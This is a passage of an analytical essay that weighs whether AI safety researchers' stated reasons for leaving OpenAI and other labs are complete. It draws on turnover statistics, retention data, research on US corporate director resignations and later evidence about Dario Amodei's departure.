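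The earliest reports, such as Kanchwala's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (2026), relayed an accusation that the three had mishandled confidential information and shared some of it with an outside AI safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports what each side said the following week. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, and Balesni believed OpenAI had fired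 them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI's statement is also an express denial, but from an employer, and it is only as informative as its details. Both sides seem to accept that the dismissals involved information going to outsiders. They disagree about whether the researchers had permission and whether the breach, if there was one, was the real reason. OpenAI could settle much of this by describing the kind of information involved, but has not done so. Joshua Achiam, who had left in July, said publicly that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the type of information mattered a great deal in judging whether such a damaging step was justified, 凤凰网 reported.

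The dismissals are evidence about how safe it felt to disagree at OpenAI that autumn, but not that someone who resigned in the same weeks did so in protest. A tally of people who "left over safety" should not include the people who were dismissed.

### Why Leike and Schulman gave different accounts

Leike and John Schulman are the most useful pair to compare, because Schulman was running alignment at OpenAI when he left, less than three months after Leike, and he answered Leike's charge almost directly. Their statements conflict less than the headlines suggested. Leike complained about safety culture and processes, which include how a company tests and releases its products. Schulman praised the leaders' commitment to investing in alignment research. Both could be right if OpenAI funded research well but released products carelessly. Their statements do conflict over computing power, which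 Leike's team had lacked and which is the main thing an alignment researcher would mean by "support".

Leike and Schulman may have seen different facts. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to the problem Leike's team worked on, and Leike had to ask for it. Schulman ran post-training, which made the products. He may never have had a request refused, and may have known little about Leike's requests. Internal records of what each team asked for and received could support this explanation, as could accounts from people who worked for both men.

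Conditions may also have changed between May and August. Leike's resignation embarrassed OpenAI, which gave it good reason to treat his successor, Schulman, well. Schulman's seat on the new safety and security committee and the renewed 20% commitment both fit this explanation. If it is right, Schulman could have been truthfully describing a company that Leike's exit had improved. Dated budgets would be the best test, and a sudden rise in computing power for alignment after May would be strong evidence for it. Kokotajlo's account is some evidence against it. He said in late August that people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI, but he had left in April and was presumably relying in part on friends who still worked there.

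Leike and Schulman may have agreed on the facts but had different thresholds for what was acceptable. Experts disagreed enormously in 2024 about how much safety research was needed. Goldman (2024) noted in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the worry about AI threatening humanity was overblown. The gap between Leike and Schulman was surely far smaller, since Schulman thought that artificial general intelligence could be two or three years away. This explanation would gain support if one of them described a budget as generous and the other described the same budget as inadequate. Brundage and Kokotajlo come close to doing that on another subject, since both said that OpenAI had made it harder to publish. Kokotajlo called this a "chilling effect" and blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff, whereas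 Brundage called some constraints reasonable and left politely.

Or Leike may have been more willing than Schulman to criticise OpenAI. Schulman had been there almost nine years and had friends among its leaders. But OpenAI's contracts gave Leike more reason to keep quiet. When he posted his criticism, OpenAI had not yet dropped its non-disparagement clause or promised to leave vested equity alone, and by August, when Schulman left, it had done both. Reluctance to criticise would also explain silence much better than the praise in Schulman's note. A private message or sworn testimony in which he was harsher than in the note would be good evidence for this explanation, but none has surfaced.

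The most likely explanation seems to be that Leike and Schulman saw different facts and that conditions had changed. Schulman had worked in a different part of the company, and he took charge of alignment work just when neglecting it had become damaging to OpenAI. Leike's accusation could therefore be entirely accurate without contradicting Schulman's denial.

Leike's post casts more doubt on the calm farewell of Ilya Sutskever, his co-lead, than on Schulman's. Sutskever wrote his confident farewell in the same week as Leike's post, and conditions can't have changed in two or three days, so a reader has to explain the difference by the two men's thresholds for objecting or their willingness to speak. Goldman and Kahn recall that Sutskever seemed to disappear from view after Altman's return in November 2023, so the two may also have seen different facts.

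Money complicates the comparison for both kinds of exit. According to 凤凰网, when Robinson's essay appeared, some readers proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Such a rule would be helpful, and more so if it also covered people who leave on friendly terms.

### Fourteen departures out of about thirty

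As more people leave a safety team, it becomes harder to believe that each had a private reason. In the best-known count, Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that a slow and steady exodus that year had reduced the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI from about 30 to about 16. Goldman's article named ten who had left: Leike, Sutskever, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

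We can work out whether 14 exits is a surprising number if we assume how often people leave anyway. Suppose that each of the 30 people has the same chance, *p*, of leaving during the period, and that they decide independently. The chance that exactly *k* of them leave is C(30, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(30 − *k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 30. Adding this up for every *k* from 14 to 30 gives the chance of 14 or more exits.

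| Each person's chance of leaving | Expected exits | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | About 0.1% |
| One third | 10 | About 9% |
| 40% | 12 | About 29% |

How surprising the exodus is depends on ordinary turnover, which most articles about an exodus don't mention. If one person in five would normally leave, the exodus is a one-in-a-thousand event and needs an explanation. If one in three would, it is unusual but not extraordinary, and at 40% it is hardly surprising.

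The result also depends on the exact count, and Kokotajlo gave round numbers. If the group had shrunk from 28 to 17, there would have been 11 exits rather than 14. With each person having a 20% chance of leaving, the chance of 11 or more exits would be about 1.5%, some sixteen times higher than the figure for 14. OpenAI had also dismissed two members of the Superalignment team that April over alleged leaks. If the 14 include them, not everyone counted left because they gave up.

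### What ordinary turnover looks like

The most widely quoted retention figures for AI companies come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the figures measure how many of the people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the company two years later. Fortune (2025) described them more loosely, as covering employees hired over the last two years. High retention would be much easier to achieve by that measure, since someone hired last month has hardly had time to leave.

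In August, Fortune (2026) reported more recent figures from the data firm Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers a company hires for each one who leaves.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The columns measure different things. A company of 1,000 people that loses 100 in a year and hires 570 has a ratio of 5.7, and so does one that loses 200 and hires 1,140, although its staff are twice as likely to leave. Fast growth raises the ratio whether or not people are happy. DeepMind comes second in one column and last in the other, partly because its ratio has dropped from about 12 in the spring of 2023 and partly because it is an older company growing more slowly than its rivals. Only the two-year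 figures help answer Kokotajlo's question.

SignalFire's figure for OpenAI means that a third of those recruits left within two years. The one-third chance in the first table might come from this figure, but Kokotajlo was describing only roughly the first eight months of 2024. If a third leave over two years at a steady rate, about 18% leave in a year and 12.5% in eight months. A group of 30 would then average about four exits in eight months, and the chance of 14 or more would be around 1 in 200,000, so ordinary turnover at OpenAI as a whole does not come close to explaining the exodus.

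But turnover among safety researchers may always have differed from the company's overall rate. SignalFire's figures cover all kinds of staff, from engineers to recruiters, and rivals compete much harder for people who understand how to control large models. Many of the 30 may also have been at OpenAI long enough for most of their shares to vest, which is a common time to leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to assess because the companies are young and fairly small. No one seems to have published a turnover figure for safety staff alone at any of these companies.

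Picking out a team because people have left it is also a problem. With 20% turnover, the chance of such an exodus from any one team of 30 is about 0.1%, but the chance of at least one among 100 teams of that size is nearly 9%. Reporters write about that team and not the other 99. This objection is weaker for OpenAI's safety staff, because people were already watching them before the exodus.

### Why people leave together

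A larger error in the calculation is assuming that people decide independently. OpenAI's safety researchers worked for the same managers, read the same internal messages, and could sell shares on the same dates. When Leike and Sutskever left and OpenAI dissolved their team, everyone on it had to reconsider their job in the same week. Leike then went to Anthropic, where he could offer former colleagues the same work, again under him.

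In an invented example, each of a team's 30 members has a 10% chance of leaving in three years out of four. In the fourth year the team's leader quits, and each member's chance rises to 50%. The average is still 20%, but the chance of 14 or more exits in a given year is about 18%, compared with 0.1% if members decided separately and each had a 20% chance every year. Nearly all of these large losses come in years when the leader quits, and in those years they are quite ordinary.

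The numbers in this example would be the same whether the leader quit over a safety dispute, a divorce or a better offer. So a cluster is good evidence that something happened to the group, but a reader needs other evidence to find out what. There was such evidence at OpenAI in 2024, where Leike had publicly blamed the company's priorities and Kokotajlo had risked most of his family's wealth to be able to criticise it. Disagreement over safety very likely contributed to several of the 14 exits.

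It is much harder to say which ones. If 20% would normally have left, six of the 14 would have gone anyway and eight are extra. If the normal figure is a third, ten would have gone anyway and only four are extra. In that second case, even if every extra exit was a protest, a name picked at random from the 14 would probably belong to someone who left for an ordinary reason. There is also evidence about individuals. Schulman, who is one of the 14, said publicly that a lack of support for alignment was not why he left. Overruling him because of the other 13 would mean treating their motives as evidence of his.

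Goldman reported that Kokotajlo could not speak to the reasoning behind all the resignations. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for what that would involve. As a former colleague, he is a better guide to their reasons than an outsider, but he left for that reason himself, and people tend to assume that others share their motives.

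### Two readings of a run of exits

Commentators who see a pattern argue that polite farewells hide it. One example is 虎嗅网's commentary, which draws on interviews that *New York Magazine* published on 5 October 2026 with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It argues that these researchers changed their minds because they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. The dangers of AI can't be the reason, it says, because the researchers knew about them before they joined, and some joined because of them. Employees complained that managers listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. On this view, someone who says "it was time for something new" may have stopped believing that arguing would help, and so may have little reason to write an angry letter.

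That account of quiet disillusionment is plausible, and it fits Kokotajlo's phrase about giving up. It would also explain why those who left did not act together. But according to the same commentary, the eight left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought research on unemployment and social change was easier to do outside a company. The magazine had also sought out people willing to talk about leaving, so it could easily have missed those who left contented.

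Company leaders see these exits as normal turnover in an unusually competitive market. After three senior people left in September 2024, Altman wrote that leadership changes are "a natural part of companies", especially fast-growing and demanding ones. Researchers outside safety also leave in clusters. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week.

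SignalFire's data support this reading to some extent. Engineers in general were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and at DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. According to TechRepublic, the firm's researchers attributed part of this to Anthropic being "the hot new startup", though the scale surprised them. If engineers of every kind were making that move, a safety researcher who made it was not necessarily protesting. However, some of those engineers may have preferred Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so concerns about safety may explain part of the general flow too.

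The people who stayed are also evidence, though lists of departures leave them out. About 16 of the 30 people Kokotajlo counted knew roughly what Leike knew and kept working at OpenAI. According to Goldman, Kokotajlo observed that some of them had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. They may have thought conditions were tolerable, or thought them bad and stayed to improve them. Kokotajlo suggested a less flattering reason, that the majority's opinion and people's own incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. His warning is fair, but majority opinion and incentives also influence people outside the company.

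A direct test would compare safety staff with other researchers of similar seniority at the same company over the same months. If 14 out of every 30 senior researchers left OpenAI in early 2024, the job market explains the safety departures. If only four out of every 30 left, something was driving out safety staff in particular. OpenAI has the records to make this comparison but has not published one.

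For individuals, it is more useful to watch what calm leavers say once they have less reason to be careful. Achiam has provided some evidence of this kind. Three months after a farewell that criticised nobody, he said publicly that OpenAI had not properly explained the October dismissals. He could have added that he had left over something similar, but there is no report that he did.

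## How often benign reasons prove incomplete elsewhere

Often, as with Joshua Achiam's farewell, nothing in the public record of an exit shows whether the stated reason is complete. A reader can then ask about the base rate, which is how often benign reasons leave something out in comparable cases. If one in fifty people who give a benign reason is hiding a grievance, a reader should want strong evidence before doubting any of them, but if half are, a small oddity is enough to justify doubt.

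To measure how often AI safety researchers' benign reasons for leaving prove incomplete, someone would have to interview them in confidence a few years later and compare their answers with their farewell posts. The closest evidence comes from other occupations. There is a good deal about company directors, because American law makes listed companies report some disagreements with directors, and a company's later accounts, lawsuits and share price give clues to what its directors knew when they left. There is also a little about ordinary employees who explained on two occasions why they left.

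### The rule on directors who disagree

A company listed on a US stock exchange has to report important events to the SEC on Form 8-K, and Item 5.02 of the form covers departures. If a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices", the company has four business days to file a brief description of the circumstances. If there was no disagreement, it only has to report that the director is leaving, and when.

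*The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, by Eckstein and Granov, explains that the director also has a right of reply. The company must send the director a copy of what it filed. A director who thinks the account is wrong can write a letter saying so, and the company then has two business days to file it publicly.

From 1979 until August 2004, a company had to disclose a dispute only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public. According to Gerdes's *Boardroom Brawls*, the SEC had proposed a stricter rule in 1978, softened it when companies objected, and went back to its original idea after Enron and other corporate scandals. A company must now disclose a disagreement if one of its officers knows that it is the reason for the director's departure, even if the director writes nothing.

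The rule has large gaps. The SEC has not spelled out which circumstances a company must describe, or in how much detail. The duty to disclose a disagreement covers directors but not other executives, so a company whose finance chief resigns over a disagreement need only report the departure. And under guidance from the SEC (2017), a company that decides not to nominate a director for another term doesn't have to file the form unless the director responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election. A board can therefore remove a dissenter without disclosing the disagreement by waiting for the term to end.

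Lawyers also help with the wording. *Director Resignations* (2005), a post on a blog for company lawyers, noted that most filings under the new rule reported no disagreement. It advised companies to "train directors in the art of drafting resignation letters", ideally letters that gave a reason and ruled out a dispute. Although the post also told companies not to hide real disagreements, its drafting advice turns "no disagreement" into a stock phrase that a director may sign without much thought. John Schulman's denial when he left OpenAI deserves more weight than such a phrase because it addressed a particular charge and no form required it.

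### Four disclosures among 3,825 resignations

Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings from 2016 to 2024 by the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They found 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives. The companies attributed four of these, about 0.1%, to a disagreement.

Two of the four disclosures covered group resignations. Six directors left the pipeline company Williams together in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive, and four left the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad in 2017 over unspecified personnel and governance matters. Dominique Mielle resigned from the utility PG&E in 2020, partly because it had decided to keep a consulting firm she objected to. Steven Shulman left the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2022 because it would not classify him as an independent director, which had kept him out of several board meetings. The four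 disclosures cover 12 people, so counting people instead of disclosures could make the rate up to three times as high, though still tiny.

The 0.1% figure does not show that the other 99.9% concealed a dispute. Eckstein and Granov classed a filing as silent whenever it didn't mention a disagreement, so a director who retired contentedly is in the same group as one who left angrily. Their total also includes senior executives, whose disagreements companies had no duty to report. They looked only at companies that were in the index when they did the study, which leaves out many that had shrunk or failed, and disputes seem to be more common at struggling companies.

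Eckstein and Granov considered the objection that most of these directors had no disagreement to disclose. They replied that board seats are well paid and sought after, so few directors, apart from older ones who are retiring, would give one up for purely personal reasons. That exception is very large, because the typical director who leaves is near retirement age. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz studied 7,154 departures in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015) and found that the typical director who left was over 69. Passing that age more than tripled a director's chance of leaving in a given year.

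Eckstein and Granov note that the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the Williams resignations the day before the company filed its form, and that PG&E's investors had known for weeks that California's governor wanted a new board. Companies seem to admit a disagreement mainly when the public already knows about it. If so, a bland official announcement is weak evidence that there was no dispute.

### Thiel, Morton and Perkins

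In February 2022 Meta announced that Peter Thiel, an early investor and a director since 2005, would not stand for re-election to its board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, praised him warmly, and Meta's filing mentioned no dispute. But in April 2023 the press reported that Thiel had thought Meta was obsessed with the metaverse, its project for shared virtual worlds, and complacent about its main social media business. He had reportedly raised this with Zuckerberg and the board before he left.

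If accurate, the reports show that Thiel disagreed with Meta over strategy, but not that he left for that reason. When Meta announced his departure, newspapers reported that he wanted to help candidates aligned with Donald Trump in that year's elections. His relationship with Meta had reportedly been deteriorating since 2018, yet he stayed another four years. So he may have been in the same position as Ines, who lost an argument over testing and then left for a job she would have taken anyway.

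Dave Morton's case is more suspicious. He became Tesla's chief accounting officer in August 2018, days before Elon Musk proposed on Twitter to take the company private, and resigned less than a month after starting. Tesla's filing reported no disagreement with him, and he raised no concerns about its leadership or financial reporting, even in his exit interview. Within days, the press reported that he had left because Musk and others would not listen to him about going private.

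Morton probably left because of the dispute, since the two came so close together and he had been at Tesla so briefly. He may still have had no concerns about Tesla's financial reporting, since his complaint was about the deal, but it is harder to believe that he had none about its leaders. Eckstein and Granov call Tesla's disclosure improper, but the rule on disagreements didn't apply to Morton because he was an officer rather than a director.

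In the best-documented case, a company left out a departing director's reason for resigning, which he had made plain to the board. In 2006 the board of Hewlett-Packard asked a director to resign after an investigation into leaks. Thomas Perkins, another director, objected strongly and quit over it. The company reported that he had no disagreement with its policies or practices, and the SEC brought proceedings against it for a misleading disclosure.

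Bland wording can also hide failure. Walmart said its chief executive, Michael Duke, was retiring, although shareholders had pressed for his removal after a bribery scandal at its Mexican subsidiary. Eckstein and Granov treat his case as another failure of disclosure, and it may be one, but he did not leave in protest.

These cases show that a filing can omit a serious conflict, but not how often this happens, because Eckstein and Granov chose cases in which information that came out later contradicted the filing.

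### Reasons that nobody can check

In *Do Outside Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing But*, Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues used statistics to study the departures of outside directors, who have no job at the company and are supposed to oversee its managers. They reasoned that a director who sees trouble coming has a motive to leave before it harms their reputation, and a motive to hide the reason to protect their shares, business relationships and chances of other board seats.

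Bar-Hava and colleagues compared the reasons directors gave with how their companies performed. When a director gave an ambiguous or uncheckable reason, or none, the company tended to have done badly recently and to keep doing badly. Share prices fell on the news and analysts lowered their forecasts, although good current results and plenty of public information about the company reduced the reaction. A later version of the study, *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but* (2021), found that investors still reacted too little, probably because the reasons sounded harmless.

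This is good evidence that some harmless reasons are a cover, but weak evidence about any particular one. Suppose ten directors resign "for family reasons". Eight have a sick parent or a new baby, and two have seen from the accounts that their companies are in trouble. The ten companies will do worse on average than others, even though eight of the directors told the truth. A director who foresees trouble may also have no dispute with the managers and only want to leave before the bad news comes out.

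The finding supports trusting reasons that can be checked, such as Schulman's wish for hands-on technical work, more than reasons that can't, such as Lilian Weng's wish for something new.

### Departures that nobody expected

Fahlenbrach and colleagues estimated the chance that each director would stay for another year, using the director's age, other jobs, attendance record and committee work, along with the company's size and results. They ignored stated reasons and called a departure a surprise if the estimate had been above 75%. By this measure, about 30% of the departures between 1999 and 2010 were surprises. The researchers then looked at what happened to the companies over the next 12 months.

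| Event in the following year | Usual frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of past accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points |
| Extreme fall in the share price in a single month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points |

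Bad events were no more common than usual after departures the model had predicted. Corrections for irregularities were about a quarter more common than usual after surprise departures. Even so, most companies had no bad event after a surprise departure. About 22 in 100 did, compared with the usual 19.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined announcements of surprise director departures that did not coincide with other company news. Only two of these directors cited a disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. Share prices fell by roughly 0.4% to 0.7% around these announcements.

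The pattern could arise because losing a good director damages a company, or because directors leave when they see damage coming. To separate these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied the deaths of 124 directors, since a death removes a director regardless of what that director foresaw. If the loss itself caused the trouble, trouble should also follow deaths. They found no significant decline in profits after deaths and no significant rise in bad events overall, so they concluded that directors tend to leave because they anticipate trouble.

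That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. The estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 124 deaths, and extreme falls in share prices did seem to become more common after those deaths. In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, a summary for investment professionals, Gocek (2017) objected that the method relies heavily on a model to decide which exits are surprising, when someone could have interviewed the directors. He also noted that some directors may have left over a fundamental disagreement about policy, which the study can't distinguish from a wish to escape bad news.

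### Directors who criticised openly

Among directors who write a resignation letter, disputes are much more common. According to Gerdes, the finance researchers Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen found about 1,100 resignations with letters between 1994 and 2006, of which 181 (about 16%) arose from a dispute. The disputes concerned how the board worked, managers putting their own interests first, financial policy or strategy. Share prices fell when the news came out. Agrawal said resigning directors "often don't hold back", while companies usually disclosed as little as they could.

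The 16% figure is too high for directors in general. For most of those years, a director could force the company to disclose a dispute by writing a letter, so those with a dispute had the most reason to write one.

*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) is more reassuring about benign reasons. Dewally and Peck examined 52 resignation announcements that reached the press between 1990 and 2003. In half, the director gave a reason such as other work, family or health, which they called "busy". They classed the other half as conflicts, even when the director gave no reason. Only about a third of the 52 cited uncooperative managers, an official investigation or lawsuit, or poor results.

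Share prices fell by 3.1% over three days after the conflict resignations and hardly moved after directors resigned saying they were too busy. The companies that the busy directors left had somewhat weak results, but Dewally and Peck found no sign of inflated pay or manipulated earnings. They concluded that these directors were not covering for management, so in this small sample the stated reason seems mostly to have been true.

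The two studies looked at somewhat different reasons, which may explain why Bar-Hava and colleagues seem to contradict this finding. Among directors who said they were too busy, the most common reason was other professional commitments, which outsiders can often check. Bar-Hava and colleagues were suspicious of vague or uncheckable reasons, which would be the safer choice for a director with something to hide.

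| Study | Exits counted | Share put down to a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Eckstein and Granov | Directors and senior executives of S&P 500 companies, 2016–2024 | 0.1% |
| Bar-Hava and colleagues | Independent directors, 2004–2012 | 1.6% |
| Agrawal and Chen | Directors who wrote a resignation letter, 1994–2006 | 16% |
| Dewally and Peck | Resignations announced in the press, 1990–2003 | A third to a half |

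The highest of these figures is several hundred times the lowest, mainly because the researchers counted very different groups. Estimates for AI researchers can vary for the same reason. A journalist who counts only those who published a farewell essay will find a far higher rate of protest than one who counts everyone who left a safety team.

None of the four figures measures concealment. A 2009 survey by the magazine *Corporate Board Member* and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite, comes a little closer. Of the directors who had resigned from a board or planned to, 26% gave concern about their personal liability and reputation as a reason. Independent directors who resigned in roughly the same period disclosed a disagreement 1.6% of the time. Many directors seem to have had uncomfortable reasons that never appeared in a filing. But a director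 can fear being sued without disagreeing with anyone, even at a company whose managers are doing nothing wrong.

### Asking the same people twice

Exit interviews allow a more direct comparison, because an employer can ask the same person again later. The best-known figures come from *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985). When the employees left, 38% blamed pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisor. Eighteen months later, 12% blamed pay and benefits and 24% blamed their supervisor.

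If the same people answered both times, at least a fifth of them switched to blaming their supervisor. They might have held back at first because the supervisor may have been writing their reference, and saying they were leaving for more money was unlikely to offend.

The later answer isn't always more accurate. Someone who has found a better boss may start to resent the old one, and someone disappointed by their new salary may forget how much the money mattered. Geoffrey Hinton's account of leaving Google changed slightly two years later, becoming kinder to the company. The employees were also describing everyday supervision, which is very different from a dispute over whether to release a model.

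Unlike an exit interview, a farewell post is public and permanent, so someone leaving has more cause to be careful. But nobody requires them to say why they are leaving, so they can omit an awkward reason without having to invent another.

### From boardrooms to AI labs

Directors owe duties to shareholders, which gives them a legal reason for silence that safety researchers don't have. Eckstein and Granov argue that two decisions by a Delaware court in 2013 left directors unsure whether resigning from a troubled company could itself make them personally liable. A researcher is more likely to worry about confidentiality, any exit agreement she signed, and shares she may not be able to sell freely.

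Resigning in protest also affects safety researchers' careers differently from directors' careers. According to Eckstein and Granov, other boards see directors who resign in protest as troublemakers and avoid them. Some AI companies may see researchers the same way, but researchers can also find work at non-profits and universities, where a principled resignation may help them. Hidden disputes should therefore be somewhat rarer among safety researchers than among directors.

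Directors and safety researchers also differ in their ordinary reasons for leaving. Directors attend perhaps a dozen meetings a year, often while holding another job, and usually leave because of age. Few safety researchers are close to retirement, but rival companies offer them large sums to move. If anything, safety researchers have more innocent reasons to leave than directors do.

Much of the evidence on directors concerns announcements that companies wrote, so it is most relevant to departures such as Johannes Heidecke's, where the press quoted only the company. It is less relevant to the departures of Schulman and Achiam, who wrote their own farewells.

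A stock market listing would do little to change this. If OpenAI goes public, it will have to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement, but a head of safety is not normally a director. If she is one of the company's top officers, it will have to report her departure but not her reasons. Otherwise, it won't have to file anything. The same rules already apply to Google and Meta.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues could also test their idea against events that have no close equivalent in AI. Thousands of listed companies publish accounts and share prices in a standard form, so a rise from 19 bad events in 100 to 22 is detectable. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and they decide how much to disclose about most safety incidents. A single suggestive case, such as Heidecke's exit shortly before the news of the Hugging Face break-in, is almost no evidence. Even if safety researchers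 foresaw trouble as well as directors do, it would take many hundreds of departures to detect the pattern.

As a rough starting point, a reader might assume that between a tenth and a third of benign reasons leave out a grievance that contributed to the exit. This range is a judgement based mainly on the survey of directors and the repeated exit interviews, and it could easily be wrong for AI companies. It covers all grievances, including those about pay, credit and difficult managers, so the share that leave out a safety dispute must be lower. It may not be much lower for people who work on safety, since their arguments with managers are more likely to be about safety. The share that leave out a decisive safety dispute would be lower still.

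This starting point applies only to people who gave a benign reason. Applying it unchanged to an explicit denial such as Schulman's would be unfair, because none of these studies measured how often voluntary denials of that kind turn out to be false.

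## What came out later

A base rate describes a group, so readers can't use it to work out which departing researchers left something out. Better evidence about one person sometimes appears months or years after they leave, when they give an interview, testify in court, or resign from another company and explain both departures. Readers can then check the original departure statement against the later account.

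Later evidence could bear on Ines's post, "I am not leaving over safety," in four ways.

| Outcome | Later evidence about Ines |
|---|---|
| Confirms | In a message from May, she told a friend she would take the laboratory even if her managers delayed the release |
| Adds | In an interview, she says that losing the argument is why she answered the university's first email |
| Contradicts | Her resignation letter gives the early release as her reason |
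| Settles nothing | A year later, she says her old company has become careless |

Her remark about carelessness is about the company as it was a year after she left, so it doesn't contradict her earlier denial of a dispute. Hinton's disappointment with Google over its weapons pledge was also about what the company did after he left. Her remark would still make the easiest headline, because a researcher who once denied a dispute would now be attacking the company.

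A benign reason for leaving is harder to contradict than an express denial of protest. If a researcher says she is moving to Lisbon to be near her parents, that is false only if her parents had nothing to do with the move, so later evidence will usually add other reasons rather than disprove hers. A researcher who said nothing when she left can criticise the company later without contradicting herself.

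### Dario Amodei and the founders of Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He had helped to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. He and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which became Anthropic. They had told OpenAI it would probably involve less product development and more research. OpenAI said it supported the move and that Amodei had always shared its goal of responsible AI.

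In its announcement, OpenAI gave a plan but no reason for the departures, and carefully attributed the plan to the people leaving. It neither mentioned nor denied a dispute.

It was accurate as a forecast for a while. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from 2024 until the summer of 2026, described the company's changes of strategy in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should make models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually came to think that pushing ahead was desirable. By September 2026 it was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's growth into an enormous business doesn't necessarily mean its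 founders lied about planning a research group.

In interviews from 2023 on, Amodei said that his group at OpenAI had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that making them bigger was not enough without work on safety. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that he had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he opposed selling AI products. He said the disagreement was about how to do these things, and he thought it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a company's leaders have to be sincere and trustworthy, and that anyone working for leaders who aren't is contributing to something bad.

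So by his account there was a safety dispute, and it was partly about whether the people in charge were honest. The 2020 announcement left this out.

A less flattering account has since emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath about a memo he had written in 2023. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had complained in the memo that Sam Altman took no firm position on Amodei "wanting to run all of research at OpenAI" and wanting the company to fire Greg Brockman, one of its founders. Sutskever testified that he didn't know Amodei's conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

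If these were conditions for staying, Amodei would have stayed at OpenAI had they been met, and the appeal of a new research project was not enough by itself to make him leave. Sutskever's testimony doesn't establish that they were conditions, or why Amodei wanted control of research. He could have wanted it because he thought OpenAI was handling the risks badly, or merely because he was ambitious.

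Sutskever was not a neutral witness either. The memo's heading for this episode was "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", which puts him on the opposite side from Amodei. The two had set OpenAI's research direction together, so if Amodei had taken charge of all research, Sutskever would have lost some of his authority.

Amodei's account has a different weakness, since he now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company since its founders quit OpenAI. An exit over safety makes a much better founding story than a struggle over who would run research. Zarkesh describes a subtler pressure. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it can't trust others to lead, which gives it an incentive to maintain negative views of its competitors,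 "especially those of Sam and OpenAI". If that is right, the founders' memories of OpenAI could have grown harsher over the years without anyone meaning to mislead.

Sutskever also testified that within days of dismissing Altman in November 2023, OpenAI's board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. He remembered Anthropic's side being excited but raising practical obstacles on a call that included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a founder. Their interest in returning once Altman had gone makes equal sense whether they had left because of how he ran the company or had wanted to run it themselves.

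The later evidence adds to OpenAI's announcement without contradicting it. A dispute with OpenAI's leaders was very likely the deciding reason Amodei left, and it was at least partly about safety. It is unclear how much of the dispute was about authority for its own sake. The colleagues who left with him may each have had a different mix of reasons, and his use of "we" in interviews is only weak evidence of what those reasons were.

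### The memo behind Sutskever's friendly farewell

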